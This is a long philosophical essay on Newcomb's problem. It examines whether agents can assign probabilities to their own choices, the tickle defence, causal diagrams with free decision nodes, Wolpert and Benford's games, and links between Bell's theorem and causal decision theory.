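*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) traces the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's theory, which defines degrees of belief by people's choices among bets. A bet on a coin reveals your confidence because you don't control the coin. A bet on your own present act is just a reward for acting one way. Accepting it shows that you want the reward, but not how likely you thought the act was.

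Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such probabilities. This seems right, since a drop of water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer would warm it and give a false reading.

Rabinowicz also questioned the third step. A woman who doubts that she will go through with having tea may not want to pay almost $10 for a ticket that can earn her almost nothing. Levi answered that if both the drink and the ticket are up to her, she has no room for doubt, since she can simply choose the combination. That is a fair answer for tea and for taking one box or two, which requires no willpower, but it is less convincing for acts that people often fail to carry out.

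Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, considers someone who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to train for a marathon. In another version, she is sure to keep up the training but needs to win a place in a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both versions. But Vavova argues that the runner should think about them differently, because keeping up the training, unlike winning the lottery, is up to her. She can learn from her record that she needs a training partner, but she would be making a mistake if she treated her failure as something that will merely happen to her. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out.

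### What the thesis would do to the calculations

Levi thinks his thesis disqualifies Newcomb's problem as a decision problem. On his reading, the story gives the probability that each kind of forecast is correct, but the EDT calculation requires the probability of a correct forecast given each choice. Converting the first into the second requires the probability of each forecast, and those figures together imply a probability for her choice.

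In the earlier example, a predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10 people out of 100, and 90% of each kind of forecast is right. If the chooser regards herself as a random member of this group, her probability of one-boxing has to be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the strong thesis rules out her assigning this probability, she can't work out that the predictor is right about only half of the one-boxers.

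Stipulating R directly, as Neal does, avoids this. R doesn't require a probability for the choice if we take conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey did, instead of defining them by the ratio Maitzen and Wilson used, which divides by that probability. Ramsey remarked that we can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. For example, you can be confident that you would feel ill if you ate a kilogram of butter, without having considered how likely you are to eat that much.

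Levi accepts theories that start from the probabilities of consequences given each option. He objects to Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. So the thesis would require reformulating EDT, but EDT would still recommend one-boxing whenever the story supplies R directly.

A chooser who has no probability for her own choice can't have one for the million being in the box either. If R is 0.9 and x is her probability of one-boxing, her probability that the million is there is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). For her to be 58% confident that it is there, x would have to be 0.6. CDT can still recommend two-boxing, because its argument doesn't depend on how likely she thinks the million is to be there.

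Alan Hájek objects to such gaps in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). In one example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Levi's view, he can't have a probability for her worrying until he has decided. Hájek also finds it odd that his confidence about what he will do should vanish when he starts to deliberate and reappear when he stops. Onlookers can have a probability for his choice throughout, although he typically has better evidence than they do.

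Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) with the example of Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and no other figure is available yet. On their view, deliberation produces the same ordinary kind of gap. But as they acknowledge, we could also say that Marple keeps her old figure and marks it as under review. So the example shows that we can tolerate such gaps, but it doesn't show that deliberation has to create them.

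A better test is whether these probabilities ever help someone decide. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, examines a case by Andy Egan in which they seem to. You are considering whether to shoot a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they miss. Of 100 people like you, 30 have the lesion, and 21 of those 30 shoot. Of the other 70, 7 shoot.

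Your chance of having the lesion is 30%, so shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. But 21 of the 28 people who shoot have the lesion. If you notice that you are about to shoot, your probability of having it should rise to 75%, and the expected value of shooting falls to −5. Evidence about what you are likely to do is then also evidence about what your act would cause, and it would be foolish to ignore it. Levi could say that you are learning from your present inclination and not from a probability for the act. He may be right, but the difference is slight when the inclination is useful because it indicates what you will do.

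In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a follower of CDT can ignore such evidence.

### The tickle defence

Even if the chooser can have probabilities for her own acts, she may learn nothing new about the forecast from her choice if she already knows why she is making it. Ellery Eells developed this idea in the 1980s to defend EDT. It is known as the tickle defence, after an urge that someone feels before acting.

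The usual illustration supposes, contrary to fact, that lung disease is caused by an inborn predisposition rather than by smoking. The predisposition also leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to do so. The table shows how many fall ill in an imaginary group of 200 people, 100 of whom feel the urge.

| | Smokers who fall ill | Non-smokers who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel the urge | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
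| People who don't | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Everybody | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

In the bottom row, smoking is associated with a higher risk, so a follower of EDT who knew only those figures would avoid it. But a woman who feels the urge knows that she belongs in the top row, where the risk is 50% whether she smokes or not. If she enjoys smoking, she should smoke according to EDT as well as CDT.

Eells held that any plausible account of the predictor's success must give the forecast and the choice a common cause, the earlier state that the predictor examined. On the tickle defence, this state affects the choice through the chooser's beliefs and desires. If she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Her probability that the million is there is then the same whichever choice she makes, so EDT and CDT both favour two-boxing by $1,000.

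The defence fails if she doesn't know her own motives well enough. Ahmed, citing Lewis, raises the possibility that she doesn't, because unconscious desires can move people as effectively as conscious ones. Bermúdez, who thinks the defence disposes of the supposed real-life Newcomb problems, answers that she needs to know only the beliefs and desires that appear in her own payoff table. If she didn't know those, she couldn't see that EDT and CDT conflict.

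This answer is not enough for Newcomb's problem. Everyone who faces it wants the money and believes that the predictor is accurate, yet some people take one box and others take both, so something else must explain the difference, such as which argument they find more convincing. A predictor that can detect this will still be right about most one-boxers and most two-boxers, even though they face the same payoffs. The chooser may not learn which argument convinces her until she has thought the problem through, and by then she has nearly decided.

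Slezak adds that a reliable predictor would foresee an attempt to notice one's urge and then act against it. Suppose 100 people all report the same leaning towards one box, and the predictor can still tell who will follow it. Each person's choice is then still evidence about the prediction, even though she knows her leaning. Neal's condition on what the chooser knows about herself guarantees something like this, so the tickle defence can't show that EDT recommends two-boxing when the condition holds. But the defence does give us a reason to doubt that the condition would hold for someone who understands herself very well.

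### Jeffrey's renunciation and Joyce's answer

EDT is largely Jeffrey's theory, so he had more reason than most to want to be rid of Newcomb's problem. In 1983 he called it "a secular, sci-fi successor to the problems of predestination". His remedy then was ratificationism, the view that you should choose an act that would still look best once you had finally decided on it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats such proposals as a conservative revision of EDT, whereas the tickle defence leaves the theory unrevised.

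Suppose R is 0.9 and, once the chooser has made her final decision, her act provides no further evidence about the forecast. If she decides to one-box, her probability that the million is there is 0.9, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both would be worth $901,000. If she decides to two-box, that probability is 0.1, so taking both boxes is worth $101,000 and taking one would be worth $100,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only decision she would still prefer to carry out after making it.

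Jeffrey later regarded ratificationism as problematic. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, does not find Jeffrey's worries compelling, but argues that valid arguments of this kind presuppose CDT. The calculation above shows why, since it keeps the contents of the box fixed while she imagines departing from her decision, which is how a follower of CDT reasons.

By 2004, Jeffrey had stopped regarding Newcomb problems as decision problems, and in *Subjective Probability* he compared them to Escher's staircase. Each flight of the staircase looks like one that a builder could make, and we see that the whole is impossible only when we follow the flights all the way round. Similarly, a chooser may find each step of her reasoning natural and then discover that the steps never lead to a decision.

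Jeffrey's draft chapter *Decision* describes Newcomb problems as cases where you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could. According to Joyce, Jeffrey came to think that the chooser has so much evidence linking her acts to states of the world that she can't see them as up to her. She can only wait to find out what she was always going to do, as someone with a rash waits to find out whether she has measles.

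Joyce answers that the person deciding is in a better position than the patient. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to what makes her do it, so by making up her mind she creates evidence that outweighs everything she knew about herself before. If 95% of people with her background take both boxes, that is good evidence of what she will do until she decides to take one, and then her decision is much better evidence. Joyce concludes that someone deliberating may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do. Newcomb problems are therefore real decisions, and he thinks they are counterexamples to EDT.

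Joyce's explanation is that a decision is a kind of belief that makes itself true. While an agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will decide on an act as it looks better to her, and she has decided when she is certain. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that accounts like this rely on a flawed notion of justification. A belief may not be justified merely because holding it would make it true. A nervous speaker may know that she will stammer if and only if she expects to, but this doesn't give her a reason to expect that she will stammer or that she won't.

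However, Joyce's answer to Jeffrey doesn't need this explanation. Liu and Price point out that Joyce's self-fulfilling belief is much the same as what Ramsey would call an intention, and they think Joyce's dispute with Levi is largely about words. On either description, the agent can make up her mind without consulting statistics about herself. Her act can be up to her and still be evidence about the past. For example, a man who decides to lend a stranger $50 may learn something about how his parents raised him, but he was no less able to decide.

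It is still hard to say how much she can learn from her act as she makes up her mind. In his 2009 slides, Joyce distinguishes two ways in which someone's growing confidence about what she will do can affect her other beliefs. Suppose everyone has one of two characters. People with the first one-box 90% of the time, people with the second two-box 90% of the time, and the predictor forecasts from character alone. The chooser starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either character, and then finds herself leaning towards one box.

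- **Free updating:** she continues to think that the million is 90% likely if she one-boxes and 10% likely if she two-boxes, however strongly she leans. EDT and CDT continue to conflict.
- **Constrained updating:** she continues to think that people with the one-boxing character one-box 90% of the time. As her confidence that she will one-box approaches 90%, she becomes certain that she has this character and that the million is there. Her act then has almost nothing left to tell her, so even a follower of EDT starts to prefer both boxes. But this preference makes her less confident that she will one-box, so her act becomes informative again.

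With constrained updating, a follower of EDT could therefore stop just short of 90%, where both choices look equally good to her. This is quite like Jeffrey's staircase. Joyce associates free updating with a libertarian view of free will, on which her past does not restrict her choice, and constrained updating with compatibilism. He leans towards constrained updating in Egan's shooting case but says he has no principled argument against free updating. If he is right to be undecided, Jeffrey's worry has some force against a compatibilist who follows EDT. It has no force against a follower of CDT, because she prefers both boxes at every stage.

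### Inferring what is in the box

The blog post *Newcomb’s problem is incoherent* (2026), by thiagovscoelho, turns the chooser's self-knowledge into an argument that the problem contradicts itself. It lists four assumptions:

1. She knows that the forecast matches her choice.
2. She knows that she will do whatever she thinks best.
3. She knows which choice she thinks best.
4. She does not know what the forecast was.

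Suppose she thinks one-boxing is best. She can infer from the second and third assumptions that she will one-box, and from the first that the predictor forecast this, which contradicts the fourth. If she thinks two-boxing is best, she can infer in the same way that the predictor forecast two-boxing. The four assumptions therefore can't all be true, and thiagovscoelho holds that the problem is no longer Newcomb's if any one of them is dropped.

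The four assumptions are inconsistent if she draws the obvious conclusions. But in Nozick's version the predictor is only near-perfect, so the first assumption is false. With R at 0.99, she can be 99% confident about what is in the box but can't know. This reply is weak on its own, because being 99% sure that the million is there is nearly as awkward for a one-boxer as knowing it.

More importantly, the assumptions describe different times. When she sits down in front of the boxes, she doesn't yet know which choice she thinks best, so the third assumption is false. Once she has worked it out, she can infer the forecast, so the fourth is false. This is no more contradictory than a student not knowing the answer to an exam question and then working it out. Newcomb's problem requires only that the box be opaque and that nobody tell her what is in it before she decides, so she can still draw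 conclusions from her own decision. Levi's weak thesis supports the same reply, because someone who is already certain what she will do has finished deliberating.

A two-boxer can keep to her decision after inferring what is in the opaque box. She concludes that it is empty, but taking both boxes still gets her $1,000 more than taking only that box. According to the blog post, a one-boxer will infer that the million is there and then think that two-boxing is best after all.

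A one-boxer can answer that her evidence for the million is her own decision, so she would lose that evidence if she changed her mind. Suppose you decide to stay at home tonight, and infer that none of your colleagues will see you at the theatre. You can't then conclude that it is safe to go. A two-boxer will reply that going to the theatre would change who sees you there, while taking the second box would not make the million disappear. This is the original disagreement between EDT and CDT. The inference gives a two-boxer another argument against one-boxing, but it doesn't show that the problem is incoherent.

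The second assumption can also fail. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak and against Maitzen and Wilson, and compares it to the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but tomorrow you will have no reason to drink.

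Burgess argues that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. A chooser who sees the boxes this way may think it best to be someone who intends to one-box, and still expect to take both. An accurate predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty, so her position is expensive, but she can describe it to herself without contradiction.

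## What follows when the decision is a node without causes

While a person is deciding how many boxes to take, it seems to her that nothing has settled her choice yet. One way to represent this in a causal diagram is to make her choice a free, exogenous node, with no arrows into it from her brain, her character or anything else in her past. Every causal diagram leaves out some causes, but this omission creates a problem in Newcomb's case. An exogenous node has to be independent of every node that is not its effect, so her choice would have to be independent of the forecast of it.

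### Three diagrams

In the simplest diagram with a free decision node, nothing links the choice to the forecast except that both affect the payout:

forecast → contents of the opaque box → payout

choice → payout

The usual diagram adds a common cause:

earlier state of the chooser → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payout

earlier state of the chooser → choice → payout

It is also possible to leave the choice without causes but make it a cause of the forecast:

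choice → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payout

choice → payout

If the forecast comes first, the arrow from choice to forecast runs backwards in time, which Nozick ruled out. The same diagram fits a more ordinary game in which the host watches you choose and then fills the box.

| Diagram | How accurate the predictor can be | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and forecast unconnected | Its accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to 1 | Take both boxes | Take both boxes |
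| Common cause | Any accuracy, up to perfect | Take one if R exceeds 0.5005 | Take both boxes |
| Arrow from choice to forecast | Any accuracy, up to perfect | Take one if R exceeds 0.5005 | Take one if R exceeds 0.5005 |

So EDT and CDT conflict only on the common-cause diagram. A record of past games can't distinguish that diagram from the one with an arrow from choice to forecast, since both can produce the same forecasts and choices, but an experiment could. Suppose R is normally 0.9, and some choosers let a fair coin decide, which the predictor can't foresee. With a common cause, the forecast would be right for only half of these choosers, because the coin has nothing to do with their earlier state. With an arrow from choice to forecast, it would still be right for 90% of them.

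### Two accuracies that sum to one

A short proof establishes the entry for the unconnected diagram. Let F be the event that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Let a be the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and b its accuracy for two-boxers. Suppose that the choice and the forecast are independent, and that each choice has a nonzero probability, so that a and b are defined.

1. The accuracy for one-boxers, a, is the probability of F given one-boxing. By independence, this is just the probability of F.
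2. The accuracy for two-boxers, b, is 1 minus the probability of F given two-boxing. By independence, this is 1 minus the probability of F.
3. Therefore a + b = 1.

The two accuracies can't both exceed one half, and if they are equal, as R requires, they are both exactly one half.

For example, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for a random 70% of people will be right about 70% of one-boxers and 30% of two-boxers. If it forecasts one-boxing more often, its accuracy for one-boxers will rise and its accuracy for two-boxers will fall by the same amount.

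Conversely, if a + b is anything other than 1, the forecast and the choice are not independent. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is therefore a natural measure of the predictor's skill. It equals the probability of F given one-boxing minus the probability of F given two-boxing. Sjölander derives that EDT recommends one-boxing exactly when this difference exceeds the smaller prize divided by the larger one, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. This is the same as Lewis's threshold, since a + b exceeds 1.001 when the average of a and b exceeds 0.5005. If the choice and the forecast are independent, the difference is zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes however little the transparent box contains.

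These three claims are therefore inconsistent if both choices occur:

- The choice has no causes.
- The choice does not affect the forecast.
- The predictor is right about more than half of the one-boxers and more than half of the two-boxers.

We can't tell from the proof which of them to reject. Someone who is certain that her choices have no causes can conclude that no such predictor exists, while someone impressed by the predictor's record can conclude that choices do have causes. But we can test the third claim. The rule Shafir and Tversky tested correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers, and these rates add up to 1.41. Even if those figures are too high, nobody would expect the answers people give in similar games to be completely unrelated to what they do next.

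The one way around the proof is for everybody to make the same choice. If all 1,000 people one-box and the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, it is never wrong, yet its forecasts are independent of the choices because the choices never vary. Its accuracy for two-boxers is then undefined. Neal excludes groups like this from Newcomb's problem.

Another way to make unconnected variables match is to discard the cases in which they don't. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) represents Newcomb's problem as a short program that picks a choice and a forecast independently, each with even chances, so the four possible combinations are equally likely. An instruction to "observe" that the choice and the forecast agree then eliminates two of them. The two that remain are still equally likely. With the paper's prizes of $1 and $10, two-boxing wins $1 and one-boxing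 wins $10, so one-boxing comes out ahead.

This records compactly that the predictor is right, but does not plausibly explain how it comes to be right. A television producer could have a predictor toss a coin for each contestant and broadcast only the games in which the coin matched the choice. Viewers would see a predictor that was always right, but a contestant in the studio would still have an even chance of finding the million, whatever she chose.

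### Wolpert and Benford's two games

David Wolpert and the physicist Gregory Benford published a closely related proof in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The paper presents the dispute through two characters, Fearful and Realist, who disagree about what the chooser and the predictor each control.

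Fearful thinks that the predictor's skill fixes how likely each forecast is given each choice, so the chooser can set only the probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate enough, she should one-box with probability 1.

Realist thinks she can set the probability of each choice independently of the forecast, because she has free will and the predictor has already made its forecast. The predictor sets only the probability of each forecast. In this game she should two-box with probability 1.

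Suppose the chooser has Realist's freedom and the predictor has Fearful's skill. Let the predictor's accuracy be α for both kinds of chooser, and let z be the probability that she takes both boxes. Among the cases where it forecasts two-boxing, the ratio of two-boxers to one-boxers is αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). Among the cases where it forecasts one-boxing, the ratio is (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). Her choice is independent of the forecast only if the two ratios are equal. If z is neither 0 nor 1, that means α² = (1 − α)², so α is one half. A chooser who could make her choice independent of the forecast could therefore reduce the predictor's accuracy to one half, and a predictor guaranteed to do better than that would rule out her independence.

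Wolpert and Benford also consider other ways to merge the games. If the chooser sets the probability of each choice, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the two are independent, the result is Realist's game again. If each party has its powers from both games and the predictor makes itself perfect, the chooser controls how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which Realist said was up to the predictor. They conclude that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which game you are playing, and that each game has a clear answer.

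Wolpert and Benford add that the order of events makes no difference to any of this. The predictor could make its "prediction" after the choice, or even by watching it. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see what he does, and Realist would have to believe he can hide his choice so completely that the predictor can only guess. This shows how much Realist is assuming, though Wolpert and Benford don't use it to argue against him.

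Their mathematics is right, but it doesn't refute the usual case for two-boxing. Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. A forecast can depend probabilistically on the choice without depending on it causally, and CDT requires only that there be no causal dependence. Neal quotes Lewis, who insisted on weighting each hypothesis about what the act can bring about by how probable the agent thinks it is, not by how probable it would be given the act. A follower of CDT can therefore believe that one-boxers usually find the million and still leave that correlation out when she calculates the value of one-boxing.

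The trouble seems to start with the claim that two variables allow only two networks. We can break down the joint probability of two variables in two ways, but neither commits us to a causal arrow. In the earlier barometer example, the needle was low on 20 days out of 100, and a storm followed on 15 of them. We can calculate the probability of a low needle and a storm as 20% × 75%, or as the 19% chance of a storm times the 15 in 19 chance that the needle was low when a storm came. Both methods give 15%, and neither implies that the needle affects the storm or the reverse. To show that they share a cause, we need a node for air pressure. Wolpert and Benford's networks have no node for the chooser's earlier state, so they leave out the diagram most two-boxers rely on.

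They say that their resolution needs no contested ideas about free will or causality, but which probabilities the chooser can "set" is surely a question about causes. Their argument does work against a two-boxer who, like Realist, says that her choice must be independent of the forecast because her will is free. Her answer is right for a game in which the predictor is guessing.

### A choice that is only sometimes free

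The definition of a free decision node also covers a direct cause of the choice that has no causes of its own but acts alongside the person's character, so her past can still influence what she chooses. The remainder in each of Sjölander's equations is a cause of this kind.

Suppose that half of all people are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, and that the predictor reads these dispositions perfectly. One time in ten, though, a free node overrides the disposition and settles the choice like the toss of a fair coin. Among 1,000 people, we would expect:

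| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition decides, forecast was one-boxing | 450 | 0 |
| Disposition decides, forecast was two-boxing | 0 | 450 |
| Free node decides, forecast was one-boxing | 25 | 25 |
| Free node decides, forecast was two-boxing | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 475 of the 500 one-boxers and 475 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.95. If we learn only that someone one-boxed, we should expect her to have won 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000. If we learn only that she two-boxed, we should expect 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000.

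Now suppose we learn instead that the free node produced the choice, and what the choice was. Of the 50 people who one-box this way, 25 have a full box, so the expected payout is $500,000. Of the 50 who two-box this way, 25 also have a full box, so the expected payout is $501,000. Two-boxing is now ahead by $1,000, whereas one-boxing was ahead by $899,000 before.

The order reverses because the two calculations use different evidence. Most people who one-box do so because they were disposed to, and the predictor responded to that disposition. Learning that someone one-boxed is therefore good evidence about her disposition, and so about the box, but learning that the free node made her one-box is no evidence about her disposition. In the last two rows above the table's total, the predictor is right about half of the people in each group, as the proof requires.

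We can recover the larger figures from the smaller ones. A one-boxer has a 90% chance of having acted on her disposition, in which case the million is certainly there, and a 10% chance of having acted on the free node. Her expected payout is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $500,000, or $950,000. For a two-boxer, the expected payout is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $501,000, or $51,000.

CDT gives the same figures as the free node, $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, because half of the boxes are full and a follower of CDT holds their contents fixed. The figures match because the free node has the same effect on the choice as an intervention. Even a follower of EDT would take both boxes if she knew that the free node was determining her choice.

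But she doesn't know this. She may feel that she is starting something new, but the 900 people who act on their dispositions presumably feel the same. It would also be odd for her to hope that the free node determined her choice. A node with no causes is unaffected by her character or by whether she has just seen a flaw in the argument for two-boxing. Someone who wants her choice to come from her own reasons should prefer to be among the 900.

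In this example, the predictor's accuracy also limits how often choices can be uncaused. If the free node decides a fraction e of the time, the predictor's accuracy is 1 − e/2. An accuracy of 0.77, as in one of Neal's examples, would let the free node decide up to 46% of the time. An accuracy of 0.99 would allow up to 2%, and perfect accuracy would allow none. So people who believe in uncaused choices can accept a predictor of modest accuracy, as long as they don't insist that every choice is uncaused.

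### Two ways to change what someone does

A woman is about to take both boxes. The predictor foresaw this, so the opaque box is empty. To say what she would have won by taking only the opaque box, we have to imagine a world in which she does so. Her brain is set for her to take both, so something in that world has to be different.

We could make a two-boxer take one box by changing only her action, after the predictor has gone. She would find the box empty and leave with nothing, when taking both would have brought her $1,000. Or we could change her brain before the predictor examines it, so that both the forecast and her choice change. She would then take one box and leave with $1,000,000.

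Altering only the act cuts the arrow from her earlier state to her choice, while altering her brain changes the common cause and leaves every arrow in place. The disagreement about Newcomb's problem can then be described as one about which change we should imagine when we ask what she would win if she took one box.

A one-boxer may object that altering only the act destroys what makes the problem interesting. If we assigned acts to 1,000 people at random, their choices would be independent of the forecasts, so the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers would sum to 1. CDT thus compares the two acts in imagined situations where the predictor has lost its skill. But pushing a barometer's needle with a finger also stops the barometer from forecasting storms, and this doesn't show that the barometer was faulty or that moving the needle changes the weather. A two-boxer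 can say that she imagines the same sort of interference to find out what her act would cause.

Altering the brain has a different weakness. It keeps the predictor accurate, but the change happens before the woman sits down in front of the boxes, so she can't do anything about it when she chooses. In the same way, we could imagine Joe becoming an athlete because he had a different father. He would then be more likely to stay healthy, but that is no reason for him to give up academic life. A one-boxer has to explain why altering the common cause makes sense in the woman's case but not in Joe's. She might say that the common cause includes the woman's own reasoning, whereas Joe's genes are not part of his reasoning.

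Nobody in the story makes either change, so the comparison does not settle whether an agent should treat her own choice as an intervention, or whether the decision belongs at the earlier node, before the forecast.

### Free choice in physics

Because of Bell's theorem, physicists who study the foundations of quantum mechanics have had to say precisely what it means for a choice to be free. John Bell proved in 1964 that, roughly, if measurement results depend only on local causes, measurements on distant particles can be correlated only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations, and physicists have observed them in experiments. Bell's proof assumes that the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of whatever determines the results.

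Colbeck and Renner's *A short note on the concept of free choice* (2013) defines a choice as free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. Suppose a physicist prepares a particle, chooses a measurement and records the result. Her choice is free only if it is independent of how she prepared the particle, but it can be correlated with the result, which depends on what she measures. The definition matches Bell's remark that free variables "have implications only in their future light cones", which are the regions that light leaving an event could reach.

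Independence from the past isn't enough to make a choice free. Two experimenters on opposite sides of the world might make choices that were unrelated to how the particles were prepared but always matched each other. Colbeck and Renner think we wouldn't want to call both choices free, since neither experimenter could have influenced the other.

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast comes before the choice, so the choice could not have caused it. On this definition, a free choice must then be uncorrelated with the forecast, and the two accuracies sum to 1, so nobody who faces a skilled predictor chooses freely. But Colbeck and Renner's earlier paper, *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012), notes that whether a variable is free depends on the causal order we assume. If we allowed the choice to cause the earlier forecast, the choice could be both free and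 perfectly predicted. A choice can therefore be free under this definition in the two diagrams where it has no causes, but never in the one where it shares a cause with the forecast.

Other physicists regard the definition as too demanding. *Relativistic Causality vs. No-Signaling as the limiting paradigm for correlations* (2016) points out that it is strictly stronger than the conditions Bell's theorem needs. *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics does not implicate the reality of experimenter free will* (2016) criticises it for assuming that freedom and determinism are incompatible, and objects to the claim that Bell supported it.

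Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, keeps the assumption but calls it "statistical independence", because calling it "free will" would rule out compatibilism by definition. This seems wise, since the usual reason for accepting the assumption has little to do with the will. An experimenter could choose her measurements on a whim or from readings of the cosmic background radiation, and it is hard to believe that such different sources would all be correlated with the hidden details of a particle. In Newcomb's problem we have reason to expect a correlation, because the predictor has examined this particular chooser to find out what she will do.

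#### A quantum version of the problem

Cavalcanti also argues that Bell's assumption is equivalent to a step in CDT, both formally and conceptually. To calculate the value of an act, a follower of CDT averages over the possible states of the world, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is, without conditioning on the act. To calculate the probability of a result, Bell averages over the hidden variables in the same way. The two steps have the same form, but they don't seem to mean the same thing. Bell's assumption is that the choice and the hidden variables are in fact uncorrelated. A follower of CDT may believe that her choice is correlated with the state of the world and still decide as if it were not.

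He uses the analogy to build a game. Alice has a long row of sealed boxes in Amsterdam, and her friend Charlie has a matching row in Brisbane. Each box supposedly contains a red marble and a green marble, each marked +1 or −1. Alice presses a red or a green button on each of her boxes and receives the marble of that colour. Charlie does the same at random, at the same moment. The host multiplies the two numbers from each pair of boxes and averages the products for each combination of colours. He then adds the averages for red-red, red-green and green-red, and subtracts the average for green-green.

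Let r and g be the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles in some pair of boxes, and let r′ and g′ be the numbers on Charlie's. The same sum for that pair is

r × r′ + r × g′ + g × r′ − g × g′ = r × (r′ + g′) + g × (r′ − g′)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the numbers are unrelated to which buttons people press, the host's total should average no more than 2. It actually averages about 2.83. The host explains that the boxes partly predict which buttons people will press, and their maker marked the marbles accordingly. Opening a box destroys the marbles, so nobody can read the prediction and defy it.

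Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if the total exceeds 2.8. Almost everyone who plays wins. But if she follows CDT and believes the host, she has to treat the numbers as fixed and unrelated to her choices, so she should expect a total of at most 2 and take the $1,000. Physicists could run this game with pairs of entangled particles instead of marbles. Cavalcanti concludes that someone who follows CDT and gives any credence to explanations like the host's should bet against quantum mechanics in some game we could really play.

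This brings the dispute about CDT closer to practice, but it depends heavily on the explanation. Alice might think instead that pressing a button in Amsterdam affects the marble in Brisbane, in a way she can't use to send a message. Her choice would then be one of the causes of the total, and she could play without violating CDT. If she is fairly confident of this, she will still play at these stakes even if she gives the host's story a small credence.

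The sum-to-one result resembles a very simple version of Bell's theorem. Both limit how well two things can match if the choice is independent of what came before and has no influence on the other side. A total of 2.83 exceeds Bell's limit of 2, and a predictor that is 0.6 accurate for each kind of chooser has a total of 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. In both cases we have to give up at least one of the assumptions. Which to give up is controversial for distant particles but much less so for the predictor, because a common cause is the ordinary explanation of how people predict one another.

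### Fourny's weaker definition

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny thinks physicists have asked for more freedom than they need. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) calls their version "independent" free choice. A choice is free in his weaker, "contingent" sense if, for each option, the agent takes it in some possible world. This places no restriction on how the choice is related to the past. A person can be free in this sense even if somebody predicted her choice perfectly, because she could have done something else.

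Fourny uses the distinction to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. If a one-boxer's choice was free in the independent sense, the past would have been the same had she taken both boxes. The million would still have been there, and the forecast would have been wrong. With contingent freedom, we may assume instead that the predictor is right in every possible world. Had she taken both boxes, the predictor would have forecast that, and the opaque box would have been empty. This is the backtracking reading that Horgan recommended. Fourny holds that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally rational but start from different conceptions of freedom.

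He illustrates the effect of assuming perfect prediction with a story about a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf before she decides whether to pay for it. On the standard analysis, Mary would keep her money once she had the loaf, so Peter doesn't hand it over and both are worse off than if they had traded. If Peter predicts perfectly in all possible worlds, he would have withheld the loaf if Mary were not going to pay. The only consistent outcome in which she gets the loaf is therefore the one where she pays. A follower of CDT will object that Mary already has the loaf and that keeping her money won't change that.

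Contingent freedom is a sensible notion, and it removes the conflict with the predictor's accuracy because it allows the forecast and the choice to have a common cause. But it doesn't favour one-boxing by itself. The recommendation to take one box comes from the further assumption that the predictor would have been right whatever the agent did, which Fourny says is optional. A two-boxer can agree that the agent could have taken one box, and that the forecast and her choice have a common cause, while denying that the forecast would have been different if she had.

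The physicists' version is harder to defend. In Fourny's statement of the problem, the predictor has been right 1,000 times out of 1,000, with some people taking one box and others taking both. If each person was equally likely to take one box or both, independently of the forecast, the chance of such a record would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰⁰. It would be unreasonable to accept the record and still believe that people's choices have independent freedom.

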